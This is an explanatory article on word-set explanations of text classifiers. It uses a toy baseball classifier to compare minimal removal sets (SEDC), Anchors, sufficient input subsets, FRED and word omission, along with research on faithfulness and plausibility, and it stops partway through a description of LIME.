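# Explaining a text classifier's decisions with sets of words, and checking the explanations

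## What a word-set explanation is and what can be checked about it

A text classifier is a program that puts a piece of text into one of a fixed number of classes, such as spam or not spam, a favourable or an unfavourable review, or a post about hockey or one about baseball. Modern classifiers compute the class from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a particular decision off those numbers. A word-set explanation is a set of words from the input text, offered as the reason for the classifier's decision on that text. For example, a spam filter that moves a message to the junk folder might show the user the set {prize, claim, urgent}.

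Hutton, Liu and Martin (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluations of Classifier Interpretability*, defined a word-set explanation as the words most useful to a classifier or a person for the decision, and had crowd workers judge such sets. Because the definition covers both people and programs, the words a person highlights can be compared directly with those an explanation program selects. The words a person marks as the reason for a label are called a human rationale. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice of collecting them to work by Zaidan and colleagues in 2007. Much of the difficulty in checking these explanations arises because "useful" is ambiguous. A word can be useful to the classifier, because the score would drop without it, or useful to a reader who wants to see why the text belongs in the class.

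### From text to class

Most classifiers do not go from text to class in one step. They compute a score, a number that grows with the evidence for a class, and compare it with a threshold. An invented classifier, small enough to check by hand, shows how this works. It sorts posts into "baseball" and "not baseball", and the post to classify is:

*Our pitcher from Maine dropped the ball in every inning*

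The text has ten distinct words. The classifier ignores capitals and word order, starts from −2.4 and adds a fixed number for each of four words that it finds:

score = −2.4 + 2.0 (pitcher) + 1.5 (inning) + 1.0 (maine) + 0.5 (ball)

All other words add nothing to the score. The classifier assigns a post to "baseball" if its score is above 0. This post contains all four words and has a score of 2.6, so the classifier assigns it to "baseball". The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts a score of 2.6 to a probability of 0.93 and a score of 0 to a probability of 0.5.

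"Maine" has nothing to do with baseball. The classifier uses it only because many of the baseball posts in the training data came from there. A person would mark "pitcher", "inning" and "ball" instead.

| Word | Adds to the score | Score without it | Probability without it | Would a person mark it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pitcher | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.65 | yes |
| inning | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.75 | yes |
| maine | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.83 | no |
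| ball | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.89 | yes |
| our, from, dropped, the, in, every | 0 each | 2.6 | 0.93 | no |

Whoever runs the classifier chooses the threshold, which affects the decision to be explained. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, distinguish a model's prediction from the decision a system makes with it. For example, a lender may grant credit to someone with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough. Suppose the operator of the baseball classifier accepts only posts with a probability above 0.95, which means a score above about 2.94. The post about the pitcher still scores 2.6, so it now falls outside the class. Each word contributes as much to the score as before, so a list of these contributions would be the same for two opposite decisions.

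Some recent classifiers return a probability for each option the user declares, without writing any text. For a yes-or-no question, the cut-off is 0.5. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited a family of these models that appeared from September 2026 onwards. The models also return a field named "confidence", which in four of the five measures only how concentrated the probabilities are. For example, probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 give a confidence of 0.632. Neither 0.896 nor 0.632 is a measured rate of correct answers. Anyone who explains such a model has to decide which of these numbers to explain.

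### What access a method needs

A model-agnostic method uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues for this approach. One kind of method feeds the classifier perturbations, which are copies of the text with words deleted, masked or replaced, and records how the output changes. The explanation can consist of words even though the classifier may run on word embeddings, which are long rows of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. If the operator later switches to a better classifier, users still get the kind of explanation they know. However, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a method that works from outside after the decision can only approximate what happened inside the classifier, and there is no guarantee that the approximation is good.

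How good an explanation can be depends partly on whether the classifier returns scores or only labels. With scores, the table above is already a usable analysis, since it shows the new score after each word is deleted in turn. With labels only, the same ten deletions all return "baseball", because no single deletion brings the score down to 0. "Pitcher" and "the" therefore seem equally unimportant, and a method can find a difference between them only by deleting several words together.

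Bare labels are not a contrived case. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Label Forensics*, describe undocumented classifiers on the web that may return a label and nothing else. Where there is a choice, researchers prefer scores. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025)

 asked language models for probabilities instead of plain classes, partly because SHAP, a method that gives each feature a weight, is generally more informative on probabilities than on labels. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a workaround for classifiers without scores: count 1 when an altered input gets the same decision as the original and 0 when it does not, and run the weighting method on those ones and zeros. Their own search for explanatory sets still needs a score, because it uses the score to choose which features to try next.

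Chatbot-style language models pose a different difficulty because a free-text answer has no one obvious number to track, and each answer takes time. Delaunay reports that an explanation from 512 altered copies of an input took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the fast decision models, compared with 4 to 41 minutes on a model that had to write out its answer or reasoning.

### One decision or the whole model

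A word-set explanation is a local explanation, meaning that it covers one decision on one text. A global explanation describes how the model behaves on any text. The baseball classifier's formula is a complete global explanation, since anyone who has it can work out every decision the classifier will make. Nobody has a formula that short for a large neural network, but Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a single decision may still be explainable. In one example, a neural network that works on sentence embeddings classified "This is not bad." as positive. The explanation gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", because only the combination made the sentence positive. "Bad" may not be a positive word for that network in other sentences, and they warn that local explanations of a flexible model can be inconsistent with one another.

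Du and colleagues instead work out what each label means across the whole model, by looking for a range of sentences that the classifier reliably puts under it. This can reveal a label whose real meaning differs from its name, but it doesn't explain why a particular post received that label.

Even in the toy classifier, a local explanation of one text is a poor guide to other texts. A second post, "The glass pitcher from Maine broke", scores −2.4 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 0.6, so the classifier puts it under "baseball". Someone who had seen only {pitcher, inning, ball} as the explanation of the first post would have had no reason to expect this.

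### A set and a list of weights

Many methods first produce attributions, which are numbers for how much each word pushed the classifier towards its decision. For the first post these are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, with six zeros. A set records only which words are included. The three words with the highest attributions form the set {pitcher, inning, maine}, which doesn't show that "pitcher" counts twice as much as "maine", or that "ball" narrowly missed being included. In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, "okay" has a weight of 0.4 and "fine" has 0.6, so a cut-off between them includes "fine" and excludes "okay" even though the difference is modest. Some forms of explanation fall between attributions and sets. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods* (2019), for example, defines an explanation as an ordered list of text fragments, which keeps the ranking.

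A set also drops the positions of its words. In "I had great expectations, but this was not a great movie", another example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, it matters which "great" someone means, but a set of words doesn't record this. A reader also can't easily tell from a set whether it is meant to be complete. Some annotators are told to highlight all the words that indicate the label and others to mark just enough to be convincing, so their sets differ in size even for the same text.

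It would be wrong to conclude that weights are simply the richer form. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show what they can leave out, using three features A1, A2 and A3, all present, and a system that decides "yes" when the score is at least 1. The score is

A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3

which comes to 22. They compute Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on the score over every order in which one could add the features. The values are 6, 6 and 10, so A3 looks most important. Yet removing A3 never changes the decision: it adds to the score only when A1 or A2 is present, and then the score has already reached 1.

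Computing the weights for the decision instead of the score fixes this fault and gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But a system that outputs "yes" only when A1 and A2 are both present gets exactly the same weights. Sets can express the difference between the two systems. The original has one explanation, {A1, A2}, because changing its decision requires removing both features. The new one has two separate explanations, {A1} and {A2}, because removing either feature is enough. Which form is better depends on whether the reader wants to know how much each word contributed or what would have changed the outcome.

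### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier relied on. Plausibility is how well it fits what people regard as good reasons for the label. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that many papers conflated the two and urged researchers to define and test them separately. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can convince people whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

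The baseball post shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. The set {dropped, ball} might well pass as a reason, since players do drop balls, but deleting both words only lowers the score from 2.6 to 2.1. It has some plausibility and very little faithfulness. The set {pitcher, inning, maine} contains the three words with the largest contributions, but a reader will not accept "maine" as a reason. The set {pitcher, inning, ball} is exactly what a person would mark and is mostly faithful to the classifier, but it hides the classifier's reliance on "maine", which a developer would most want to know about.

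Something similar happens with real classifiers. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient's stay would be long or short. They ranked the words with LIME, a method that estimates weights from many altered copies of a text. Over 20 test cases, removing the top one or two words typically cut the model's confidence sharply, and far more than removing random words. Yet the most frequent words in the top ten included "no", "and", "Your" and underscores left over from formatting, which no doctor would give as reasons. The sample is small and covers only one hospital task, but it is enough to show that a word can matter to a classifier without looking like a good reason.

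Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation perhaps the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They reject human labels as a standard of faithfulness too, because an explanation has to work for wrong decisions as well as right ones. In the post about the glass pitcher, for example, a person would not mark any word as a reason for "baseball", but {pitcher, maine} is a good explanation of the classifier's decision.

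They propose to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and somebody can always find an input on which it misleads. That seems right especially for word sets, which discard weights, word order and the starting value of −2.4.

### Four questions to keep apart

An explanation is faithful if its words affect the classifier's output. One can investigate this without asking for people's opinions, by changing the words and observing the output.

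One check is whether the words match a reference, which can be the words people marked or the name or description of the class. In {pitcher, inning, maine}, a person would mark the first two words, and none of the three appears in the class name "baseball". A good match is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but a plausible explanation need not be faithful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) found that explanations built from pairs of phrases did best on most of the properties she tested, but showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and one measure of faithfulness.

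*Satisfaction* is a person's own judgement that an explanation is clear, sufficient and useful to them. A reader can be entirely satisfied with {pitcher, inning, ball} without learning about Maine.

*Do the words help people do something?* Sun treats this as a separate dimension, utility. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, observe that someone might accept the explanation of why a claim is misleading and share the claim anyway. An explanation can also help people without being faithful to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.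 A task for testing utility has to fit the kind of help one cares about. For instance, one could show people the explanation of the first baseball post and ask them to predict how the classifier will label the text about the glass pitcher from Maine.

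## Finding words that would change or fix the decision

Some methods return a set of words directly, without first weighting every word. These can be removal sets, whose deletion changes the class, or sufficient sets, which preserve the class even when the rest of the text is deleted or changed. A word can matter in one sense but not the other, and most texts have several valid sets of each type.

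### Minimal removal sets

Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, define the explanation of a decision as a set of words that meets three conditions:

1. Every word in the set occurs in the text.
2. Deleting all of them, wherever they occur, changes the predicted class.
3. Deleting only some of them does not change it.

The third condition makes the set minimal. Without it, the whole text would count as an explanation of almost any decision.

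In the baseball post, a removal set has to lower the score by at least 2.6. Three minimal sets do so: {pitcher, inning} lowers it by 3.5, and {pitcher, maine} and {inning, maine, ball} each lower it by 3.0. Deleting {pitcher, ball} lowers it by only 2.5, which leaves a score of 0.1 and the post still classified as "baseball". Deleting the three words with the highest attributions, {pitcher, inning, maine}, does change the class, but this set fails the third condition because deleting only "pitcher" and "inning" is enough.

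A minimal set is not always a smallest set. The set {inning, maine, ball} has no unnecessary words, but it is one word longer than the other two. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) makes the same distinction for sufficient sets and notes that a minimum-size set is generally harder to find, because the search has to compare all the valid sets instead of just shrinking one of them.

### How SEDC searches

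The sure way to find the smallest set is to try every single word, then every pair, and so on. The baseball post has only 1,023 possible sets. A page with 100 distinct words has about 2.5 × 10^17 sets of 15 words, so Martens and Provost wrote a search that tries a tiny fraction of them. They call it SEDC, for Search for Explanations for Document Classification. It needs the classifier's score as well as its label, and it works as follows:

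1. Delete each word on its own and record the new class and score. Any word that changes the class by itself is an explanation.
2. From the combinations that have not changed the class, take the one that moved the score furthest towards the other class. Extend it by each remaining word in turn. This is the best-first part of the search.
3. Skip every combination that contains an explanation already found, because it cannot be minimal. This is the pruning.
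4. Add the combinations that change the class to the list of explanations, keep the rest as candidates and go back to step 2, up to a limit of 30 rounds in the published pseudocode.

On the baseball post, deleting any one of the ten words does not change the class. Deleting "pitcher" comes closest, so SEDC next tries deleting it together with each of the other nine. Two of these pairs change the class, {pitcher, inning} with a score of −0.9 and {pitcher, maine} with a score of −0.4. SEDC finds both smallest sets after 19 queries to the classifier.

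SEDC does not find {inning, maine, ball}. After the first round, the best candidate is {pitcher, ball}, with a score of 0.1. Adding "inning" or "maine" would produce a set that contains an explanation already found, so SEDC prunes those sets and adds words such as "our" and "the", which leave the score at 0.1. There are 64 sets made up of "pitcher", "ball" and some selection of the six words that do not affect the score. All of them come before "inning" in the queue, so the 30 rounds run out before SEDC reaches it. Martens and Provost say that the search may miss some minimal sets, and this can easily happen even in a very small example.

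The version in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) stops at the first set it finds, which suits users who want only one explanation. Two related methods, LIME-C and SHAP-C, remove words in an order set by a list of weights instead of searching for the order.

### Why linear models are a special case

In a linear model, such as the baseball classifier, each word adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other words. Deleting the k words with the largest contributions therefore lowers the score at least as much as deleting any other k words. For example, if deleting the top two words doesn't change the class, deleting any other two won't either. SEDC deletes words in this order, so the first set it finds that changes the class is as small as possible.

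Martens and Provost prove this for models that use only whether each word is present. They extend it to models that use word counts or tf-idf values, which weight a word's count by how rare the word is across documents. The result also holds when a logistic function is applied to the score, because the function doesn't change the order of the scores.

The argument fails once words interact, as in the three-feature system that Fernández-Loría and colleagues used against Shapley values. Its score is A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3, which is 22 when all three features are present. Removing A1 or A2 lowers the score to 11, while removing A3 lowers it to 2, so SEDC removes A3 first. Removing A1 or A2 as well leaves a score of 1, which is still enough for a "yes". SEDC then removes the last feature, the score drops to 0 and the search returns {A1, A2, A3}. But removing only A1 and A2 also gives 0,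 so A3 is superfluous and the first set found is neither the smallest nor minimal.

Martens and Provost offer two repairs. The first checks whether part of a set that SEDC has found is enough to change the decision, which restores minimality. They saw no case in their experiments where this was necessary. The second tries to swap several words of a set for a smaller number of new ones. It shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, by one word, and took up to two hours per explanation, so they left it out. These checks suggest that losing the guarantee did little harm on the models they tried, which were support vector machines, a kind of classifier common before neural networks became the standard for text classification. The checks don't show how often SEDC would go wrong on a large language model.

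### A study of 25,706 web pages

The main test used 25,706 web pages, half of them labelled as adult content, from a firm that helps companies keep their online advertisements away from pornography. The vocabulary had 73,730 words. Martens and Provost trained a linear and a non-linear support vector machine, which classified 96.2% and 93.3% of the test pages correctly, and used SEDC to explain why pages were classified as adult. They allowed at most 30 words per explanation.

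| | Linear model | Non-linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions explained | 84% | 82% |
| Average words in the smallest set | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Average sets found per page | 25 | 28 |
| Average time to the first set | about 3 seconds | about 169 seconds |

The non-linear model was slow because each query took longer, not because the search backtracked more. The times come from a desktop computer of the period and matter less than the number of queries. For a page with 100 distinct words and a 15-word explanation, the search makes about 1,400 queries to a linear model, regardless of vocabulary size.

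Fifteen words is a lot to read, although it is a tiny part of the vocabulary. Many of the sets make sense after a little thought. "Welcome" and "enter" appear often because adult sites tend to open with a page that asks visitors to confirm their age. Other sets expose errors. The classifier labeled one harmless page "adult" because of {searches, airline}, and deleting these two words lowered the page's score from 0.124 to −0.008. Another harmless page got the same label because of {welcome, searches, jpg, investments, index, fund, domain}. Its closest match in the training data shared 44 of its 57 words and was also labeled "adult", so a developer would know where to look for the fault.

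The study also supports explaining decisions one at a time. Martens and Provost tried to explain the pages' classifications with a single list of the model's highest-weighted words. The list needed more than 2,000 words to contain a full explanation for half of the pages. The explanations for 100 pages used 810 different words, including some Spanish ones.

Martens and Provost showed that short sets of words exist for most of these decisions and that a computer can find them. They didn't test whether managers or customers understood the classifier better after seeing the sets.

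### When the search finds no removal set

An empty result can be informative, but its meaning depends on the class. SEDC is for explaining decisions that put a text in a class of interest, such as "adult" or "baseball". The opposite class is often a default, assigned when there isn't enough evidence for any other. A post without any of the four baseball words scores −2.4, and deleting words can't raise that score. The right explanation is that the post contains none of the four words, and no set of words from the post can express this.

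A text can also land in the default class because some words count against the class of interest and outweigh the others, in which case a removal set can exist. The linear model wrongly classified 46 adult pages as clean, and SEDC found an explanation for all of them. Deleting "watch" and "bikini" from one page changed its class to adult. A developer can use removal sets to find words with misleading weights.

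If the text is in the class of interest and the search still fails, the text usually contains too much evidence for that class. It may have dozens of words that each add a little to the score, or many that each add a lot, so that deleting 30 of them still leaves the score above the threshold. The failure does not mean that the words hardly mattered. Martens and Provost suggest showing the best partial set in such cases.

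This may be why explanations were easier to find for the model's mistakes. SEDC explained 90.3% of the pages that the linear model wrongly put in the adult class, using 9.2 words per explanation on average. It explained only 76.0% of the pages correctly put there, using an average of 15.3 words. Pages that barely cross the threshold need fewer words removed to cross back, and the wrongly classified pages probably include more of these.

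### Anchors: holding words fixed

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, instead looked for words that fix the decision when the rest of the text varies. They return to the "not bad" example. If "not" and "bad" stay in "This movie is not bad" and other words replace the rest, a neural network nearly always still classifies the sentence as positive. The two words are an anchor, a rule for predicting the class whenever it applies.

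Two quantities describe an anchor. *Precision* is the probability that an altered text which still contains the anchor's words gets the same class as the original:

precision(A) = P(class of altered text = class of original | altered text contains A)

*Coverage* is the probability that the rule applies to an altered text. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and, among the anchors that meet this threshold, prefer the one with the highest coverage. *MAnchors* (2025), a paper on speeding up the method, explains that each word added to the rule tends to raise its precision and lower its coverage. For example, the rule {not, bad} applies to many reviews, but a rule made of every word in the sentence applies to hardly any.

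Nobody can compute the precision exactly for a large classifier, because there are too many altered texts. Anchors estimates it from samples:

1. Start with an empty rule and form a candidate from each word of the text.
2. Create altered texts that contain a candidate's words, classify them and count how often the class stays the same. Most of the samples go to candidates that are hard to tell apart, so the method wastes few queries on hopeless ones.
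3. Keep the ten best candidates and extend each by one more word.
4. Accept a candidate once the samples show with high confidence that its precision is above 0.95. Stop when no extension could have a higher coverage than the best anchor found so far.

Anchors can explain classifiers that return labels without scores, because it only counts how often the class stays the same. It can always return an anchor, because the whole text is an anchor with a precision of 1.

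An anchor's precision can be calculated exactly for the baseball post if each word outside the anchor is removed with probability one half. With no word fixed, the post stays under "baseball" in 56% of cases. With "pitcher" fixed, it leaves the class only if "inning", "maine" and "ball" are all removed, which happens with probability 1/8. The precision of {pitcher} is therefore 0.875, below the required 0.95. Fixing "ball" as well keeps the score at 0.1 or higher whichever other words are removed, so {pitcher, ball} has a precision of 1.0.

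| Set | Score after deleting it | Minimal removal set? | Score if only it remains | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {pitcher} | 0.6 | no | −0.4 | 0.875 |
| {pitcher, inning} | −0.9 | yes | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| {pitcher, maine} | −0.4 | yes | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| {pitcher, ball} | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| {inning, maine} | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| {inning, maine, ball} | −0.4 | yes | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The set {pitcher, ball} shows the difference between the two types of set. The two words are enough for "baseball", but the post doesn't need them, because "inning" and "maine" are also enough. The anchor therefore doesn't mean that the decision would have been different without these words. The two types are still connected, because a removal set must include at least one word from every sufficient set. Any sufficient set left intact would keep the decision the same.

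Removal sets also tend to get longer, and anchors shorter, as the classifier's confidence increases. If the classifier started from −4.9 instead of −2.4, the post would score 0.1, so deleting any one of the four words would change the class, and an anchor would need all four. If it started from −0.4, the post would score 4.6. Any one of the four words would then be an anchor, and the class would change only if all four were deleted.

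Ribeiro and colleagues encountered the long-anchor problem with a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one man, the model gave a probability of 0.57, and the anchor had nine of the twelve possible conditions. A user could learn little from it except that the decision was close, and they suggest using a list of weights in such cases. They also note that two anchors for different classes could apply to the same new text, although they consider this unlikely.

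### What Anchors selects on text

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that produce weights, notes that researchers still widely use Anchors as a baseline. The program they run often differs from the published description. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, examined the official program. By default, it replaces each word outside the anchor with probability one half, using a placeholder instead of a similar word. The resulting texts are unnatural, which can mislead a classifier. The program also looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage, because computing coverage takes a lot of computation and requires a collection of texts that the user may not have.

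They then analysed an idealised version that checks every possible anchor. It picks the shortest anchor with sufficient precision, breaking ties by higher precision and then at random. This version never includes a word that the classifier ignores, but the real program can, because it works with estimates.

If a text repeats a word often enough, the anchor can omit it even though the classifier still requires it. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!" the anchor is {very, good}, but if "very" occurs five times, it drops out of the anchor. The placeholder replaces all five copies with a probability of only 1/32, so {good} alone has a precision of about 0.97, which meets the threshold. With four copies the probability is 1/16, and {good} falls short. When Lopardo and colleagues ran the real program 100 times on each version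 of the text, "very" disappeared from most anchors at the fifth copy.

For linear models, they proved that the idealised version adds words approximately in order of coefficient times rarity until the precision is high enough, and that it leaves out words that count against the class. To see whether the real program does the same, they trained logistic models on three sets of reviews and compared each anchor with the top words of that ranking. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. It was 0.69 for restaurant reviews but only 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for film reviews from IMDb. On texts where the model's probability was below 0.75, the overlap rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59.

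Lopardo and colleagues attribute the low values to the number of equally good anchors. When the classifier is confident, many short sets pass the threshold, and the program returns one more or less at random. They found similar overlaps for neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, where they ranked words by how strongly the output responds to a small change in each. The baseball post has the same problem, since four pairs have a precision of 1.0. A run could return {pitcher, ball}, which looks sensible, or {inning, maine}, which looks odd. Anyone using Anchors on a confident decision should run it more than once.

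### Sufficient input subsets

Anchors lets the words outside the chosen set vary. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) use a simpler test, hiding all of those words and checking whether the score still reaches the threshold. They call a minimal set of words that passes this test a sufficient input subset. Their method keeps finding such sets, with no words in common, until the remaining words can no longer support the decision.

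The search starts with the full text and repeatedly hides the word whose loss lowers the score least, until no words are left. The words hidden last are the most important. The method then adds words back in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, and stops as soon as the restored words alone bring the score to the threshold. It then permanently hides this set and repeats the search on the rest of the text.

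In the baseball post, the search removes the six idle words first, followed by "ball", "maine", "inning" and finally "pitcher". "Pitcher" alone scores −0.4, but "pitcher" and "inning" together score 1.1, so {pitcher, inning} is the first set. "Maine" and "ball" together score only −0.9, so the search ends with only one set in the collection. That set doesn't include "maine", although {pitcher, maine} and {inning, maine} would also be sufficient. The rule that sets can't share words keeps the collection short, but it also excludes these two.

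Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single word from a set drops the score below the threshold, and that hiding all the words in the collection changes the decision unless the collection contains every word in the text. The collection therefore also works as a removal set, though not necessarily a minimal one. Their search starts from the full text because words may work only in combination, which a search that adds one word at a time can miss. The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length. As with SEDC, default decisions have no explanation, so the method returns nothing if an average input already reaches the threshold.

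Carter and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that predict ratings from beer reviews. For positive predictions about aroma, they compared their sets with the top words from several weighting methods, including LIME. Lists of top words that were the same length as their sets often failed to keep the score above the threshold. Extending the lists until they passed made them considerably longer. This is partly expected, since only their method searches for short sufficient sets, but it does show that a list of top words cannot simply replace a sufficient set.

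In some of the reviews, a person had marked the sentences about aroma. When Carter and colleagues gave the network only these sentences, it often did not produce a similar score, so it was basing many decisions on other parts of the review. The sufficient sets were more likely to lie inside the marked sentences when those sentences preserved the score, with a correlation of 0.49.

Sets from many reviews can also reveal differences between two models. Carter and colleagues trained a second network with a different design on the same task. Sets sufficient for one network were typically not sufficient for the other. The second network often relied on general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", which could just as well refer to taste, while the first used more combinations such as "complex" with "aroma".

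They also criticise removal sets. A search for deletions that flip the decision can pick odd words that exploit a quirk of the model, and the result depends on the rest of the text. A sufficient set doesn't depend on the rest of the text, but a review reduced to three words is very unlike anything in the network's training data, so a high score on it may also result from a quirk of the model.

### FRED: a large drop instead of a new class

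SEDC returns nothing when no short set of words changes the class. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) introduces FRED, which avoids this with a weaker requirement. It looks for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the classifier's average confidence by a chosen share, 15% by default.

FRED creates about 3,000 copies of the text, giving every word in each copy an even chance of being masked or replaced. The classifier's average confidence over all copies is the baseline. For each candidate set of words, FRED takes the copies in which all of those words are missing and compares their average confidence with the baseline. It starts with single words and moves on to larger sets, up to ten words, until the average falls far enough below the baseline. FRED uses the same copies for every candidate set, so a larger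 search needs no further queries to the classifier.

When the altered copies of the post are made by deleting words, the average probability of "baseball" over all copies is 0.52. Over the copies without "pitcher" it is 0.32, a drop of 38%, so {pitcher} is the explanation at the default setting. But the classifier still labels the original post "baseball" after "pitcher" is deleted. If the user requires a drop of one half, no single word is enough, and {pitcher, inning} produces the largest drop. FRED's set shows which words have a strong influence, and its size depends on the drop the user requires.

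For linear models, Lopardo and colleagues prove that FRED adds words in order of coefficient times rarity, as Anchors does, and leaves out words that count against the class. The two methods differ on the classifier that requires both "very" and "good". If each word occurs once, the anchor contains both, but FRED picks only one because removing either changes the decision. When the counts differ, FRED picks the word that occurs less often.

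They also compared FRED with Anchors, LIME and SHAP on reviews and tweets, and concluded that FRED's explanations are significantly more faithful. The figures support this only in part. When RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, classified restaurant reviews, deleting FRED's words lowered its confidence by 0.548 on average, compared with 0.538 for Anchors and 0.528 for LIME, and the standard deviations were about 0.49. On film reviews the drop was 0.249 for FRED and 0.228 for Anchors, but FRED's sets covered 6.9% of the text, compared with 3.7% for Anchors. FRED has a clearer advantage in stability. When they ran each method again on the same film review, the overlap with the first explanation was 0.86 for FRED and 0.64 for Anchors.

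Some later methods try to change the class by replacing words, for example "liked" with "hated", instead of deleting or masking them. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares these methods and finds that the versions written by language models read naturally but often fail to change the class.

### What to show when several sets are valid

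In the web-page study, SEDC found an average of 25 explanations per page for the linear model, about 12 of which were of the smallest size. All are equally correct, since each meets all three conditions. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for sufficient sets, where one set may tell the reader too little and all of them may be too many to understand.

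Often the sets are nearly the same. Martens and Provost also explained decisions on posts from 20 internet discussion groups, reduced to word stems. For one post from the baseball group, they list three sets of eight stems. The sets share seven stems: "miller", "brave", "gatech", "nl", "seri", "team" and "game". The eighth is "technologi", "institut" or "plai". A display could print the seven shared stems once and list the other three as alternatives. This would also draw attention to "gatech", which looks like part of an address at the Georgia Institute of Technology and, like "maine", has little to do with baseball.

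*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) gives a formal version of this idea for sufficient sets. It treats two sets as equivalent if they apply to exactly the same cases, which can happen when some features always go together, and keeps one set from each group of equivalent sets. In text, this would help with fixed phrases and addresses, but not with {pitcher, inning} and {pitcher, maine}, which apply to different posts.

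Biradar and colleagues instead combine all the sets into one score per word. They propose three formulas, two from the theory of voting power and one from a measure of causal strength, and show which requirements each satisfies. Counting the sets that contain each word gives an idea of how this works. Of the four minimal sufficient sets in the baseball post, "pitcher" is in three, "inning" and "maine" are in two each and "ball" is in one. Of the three minimal removal sets, "pitcher", "inning" and "maine" are in two each and "ball" is in one. "Maine" is hard to overlook in these counts, but the reader no longer sees which words work together, which was the reason for using sets.

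Which removal sets to show should depend on what the reader needs. Someone who wants to know what would have changed the decision can use one of the smallest sets, provided the display indicates that there are others. A developer looking for faults needs as many different sets as possible, because the suspicious word may be in only some of them. For the baseball post, a program that stops at its first result would show {pitcher, inning}, which looks reasonable, and miss {pitcher, maine}, which is just as short and valid but reveals the fault.

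Choosing the set that looks most sensible makes the explanation more plausible but no more faithful, and it systematically removes evidence that the classifier has learned something silly. If there are three sets of two or three words each, the simplest solution is to print them all. If there are 25 sets of 15 words each, a display can show two that overlap as little as possible, give the total number of sets, and list the remaining words by how many sets contain them.

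## Weighting words with LIME and SHAP and cutting the list to a set

LIME and SHAP, the most widely used explanation methods, give every word in the text a weight instead of returning a set, so the user has to decide which words to keep. Both are easier to understand after a simpler method with the same aim, which deletes one word at a time.

### Deleting one word at a time

Word omission deletes each distinct word in turn and uses the drop in the classifier's score as that word's weight. For the baseball post, this takes 11 queries, one for the full text and one for each of the ten words. The resulting weights exactly match those in the classifier's formula.

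Word omission fails when words can substitute for each other. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) uses a small model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and returns 0 otherwise. If a review contains all three words, removing any one of them leaves the output at 1, because either "food" or the other two words remain. Word omission therefore gives every word in the review a weight of 0, including the three that decide the output.

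Trained models can behave the same way. In *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues ran SEDC, which starts by deleting one feature at a time, on several nonlinear models. For some models, no single deletion changed the score, so the search had to continue from a randomly chosen feature.

The baseball classifier has a milder version of the problem when it outputs probabilities. Deleting "pitcher" alone lowers the probability by 0.285, and the drops from deleting each of the four words separately add up to 0.605. But deleting all four together lowers the probability by 0.848, from 0.931 to 0.083. Each word looks less important than it is because the other three keep the probability high. A method has to delete several words at once to measure their combined effect.

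### How LIME works on text

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, deletes words at random and fits a simple formula to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau describe the default version for text:

1. Draw a number s between 1 and d, the number of distinct words in the text, with every value equally likely. Pick s words at random and delete every occurrence of each. Repeat this to make 5,000 altered copies.
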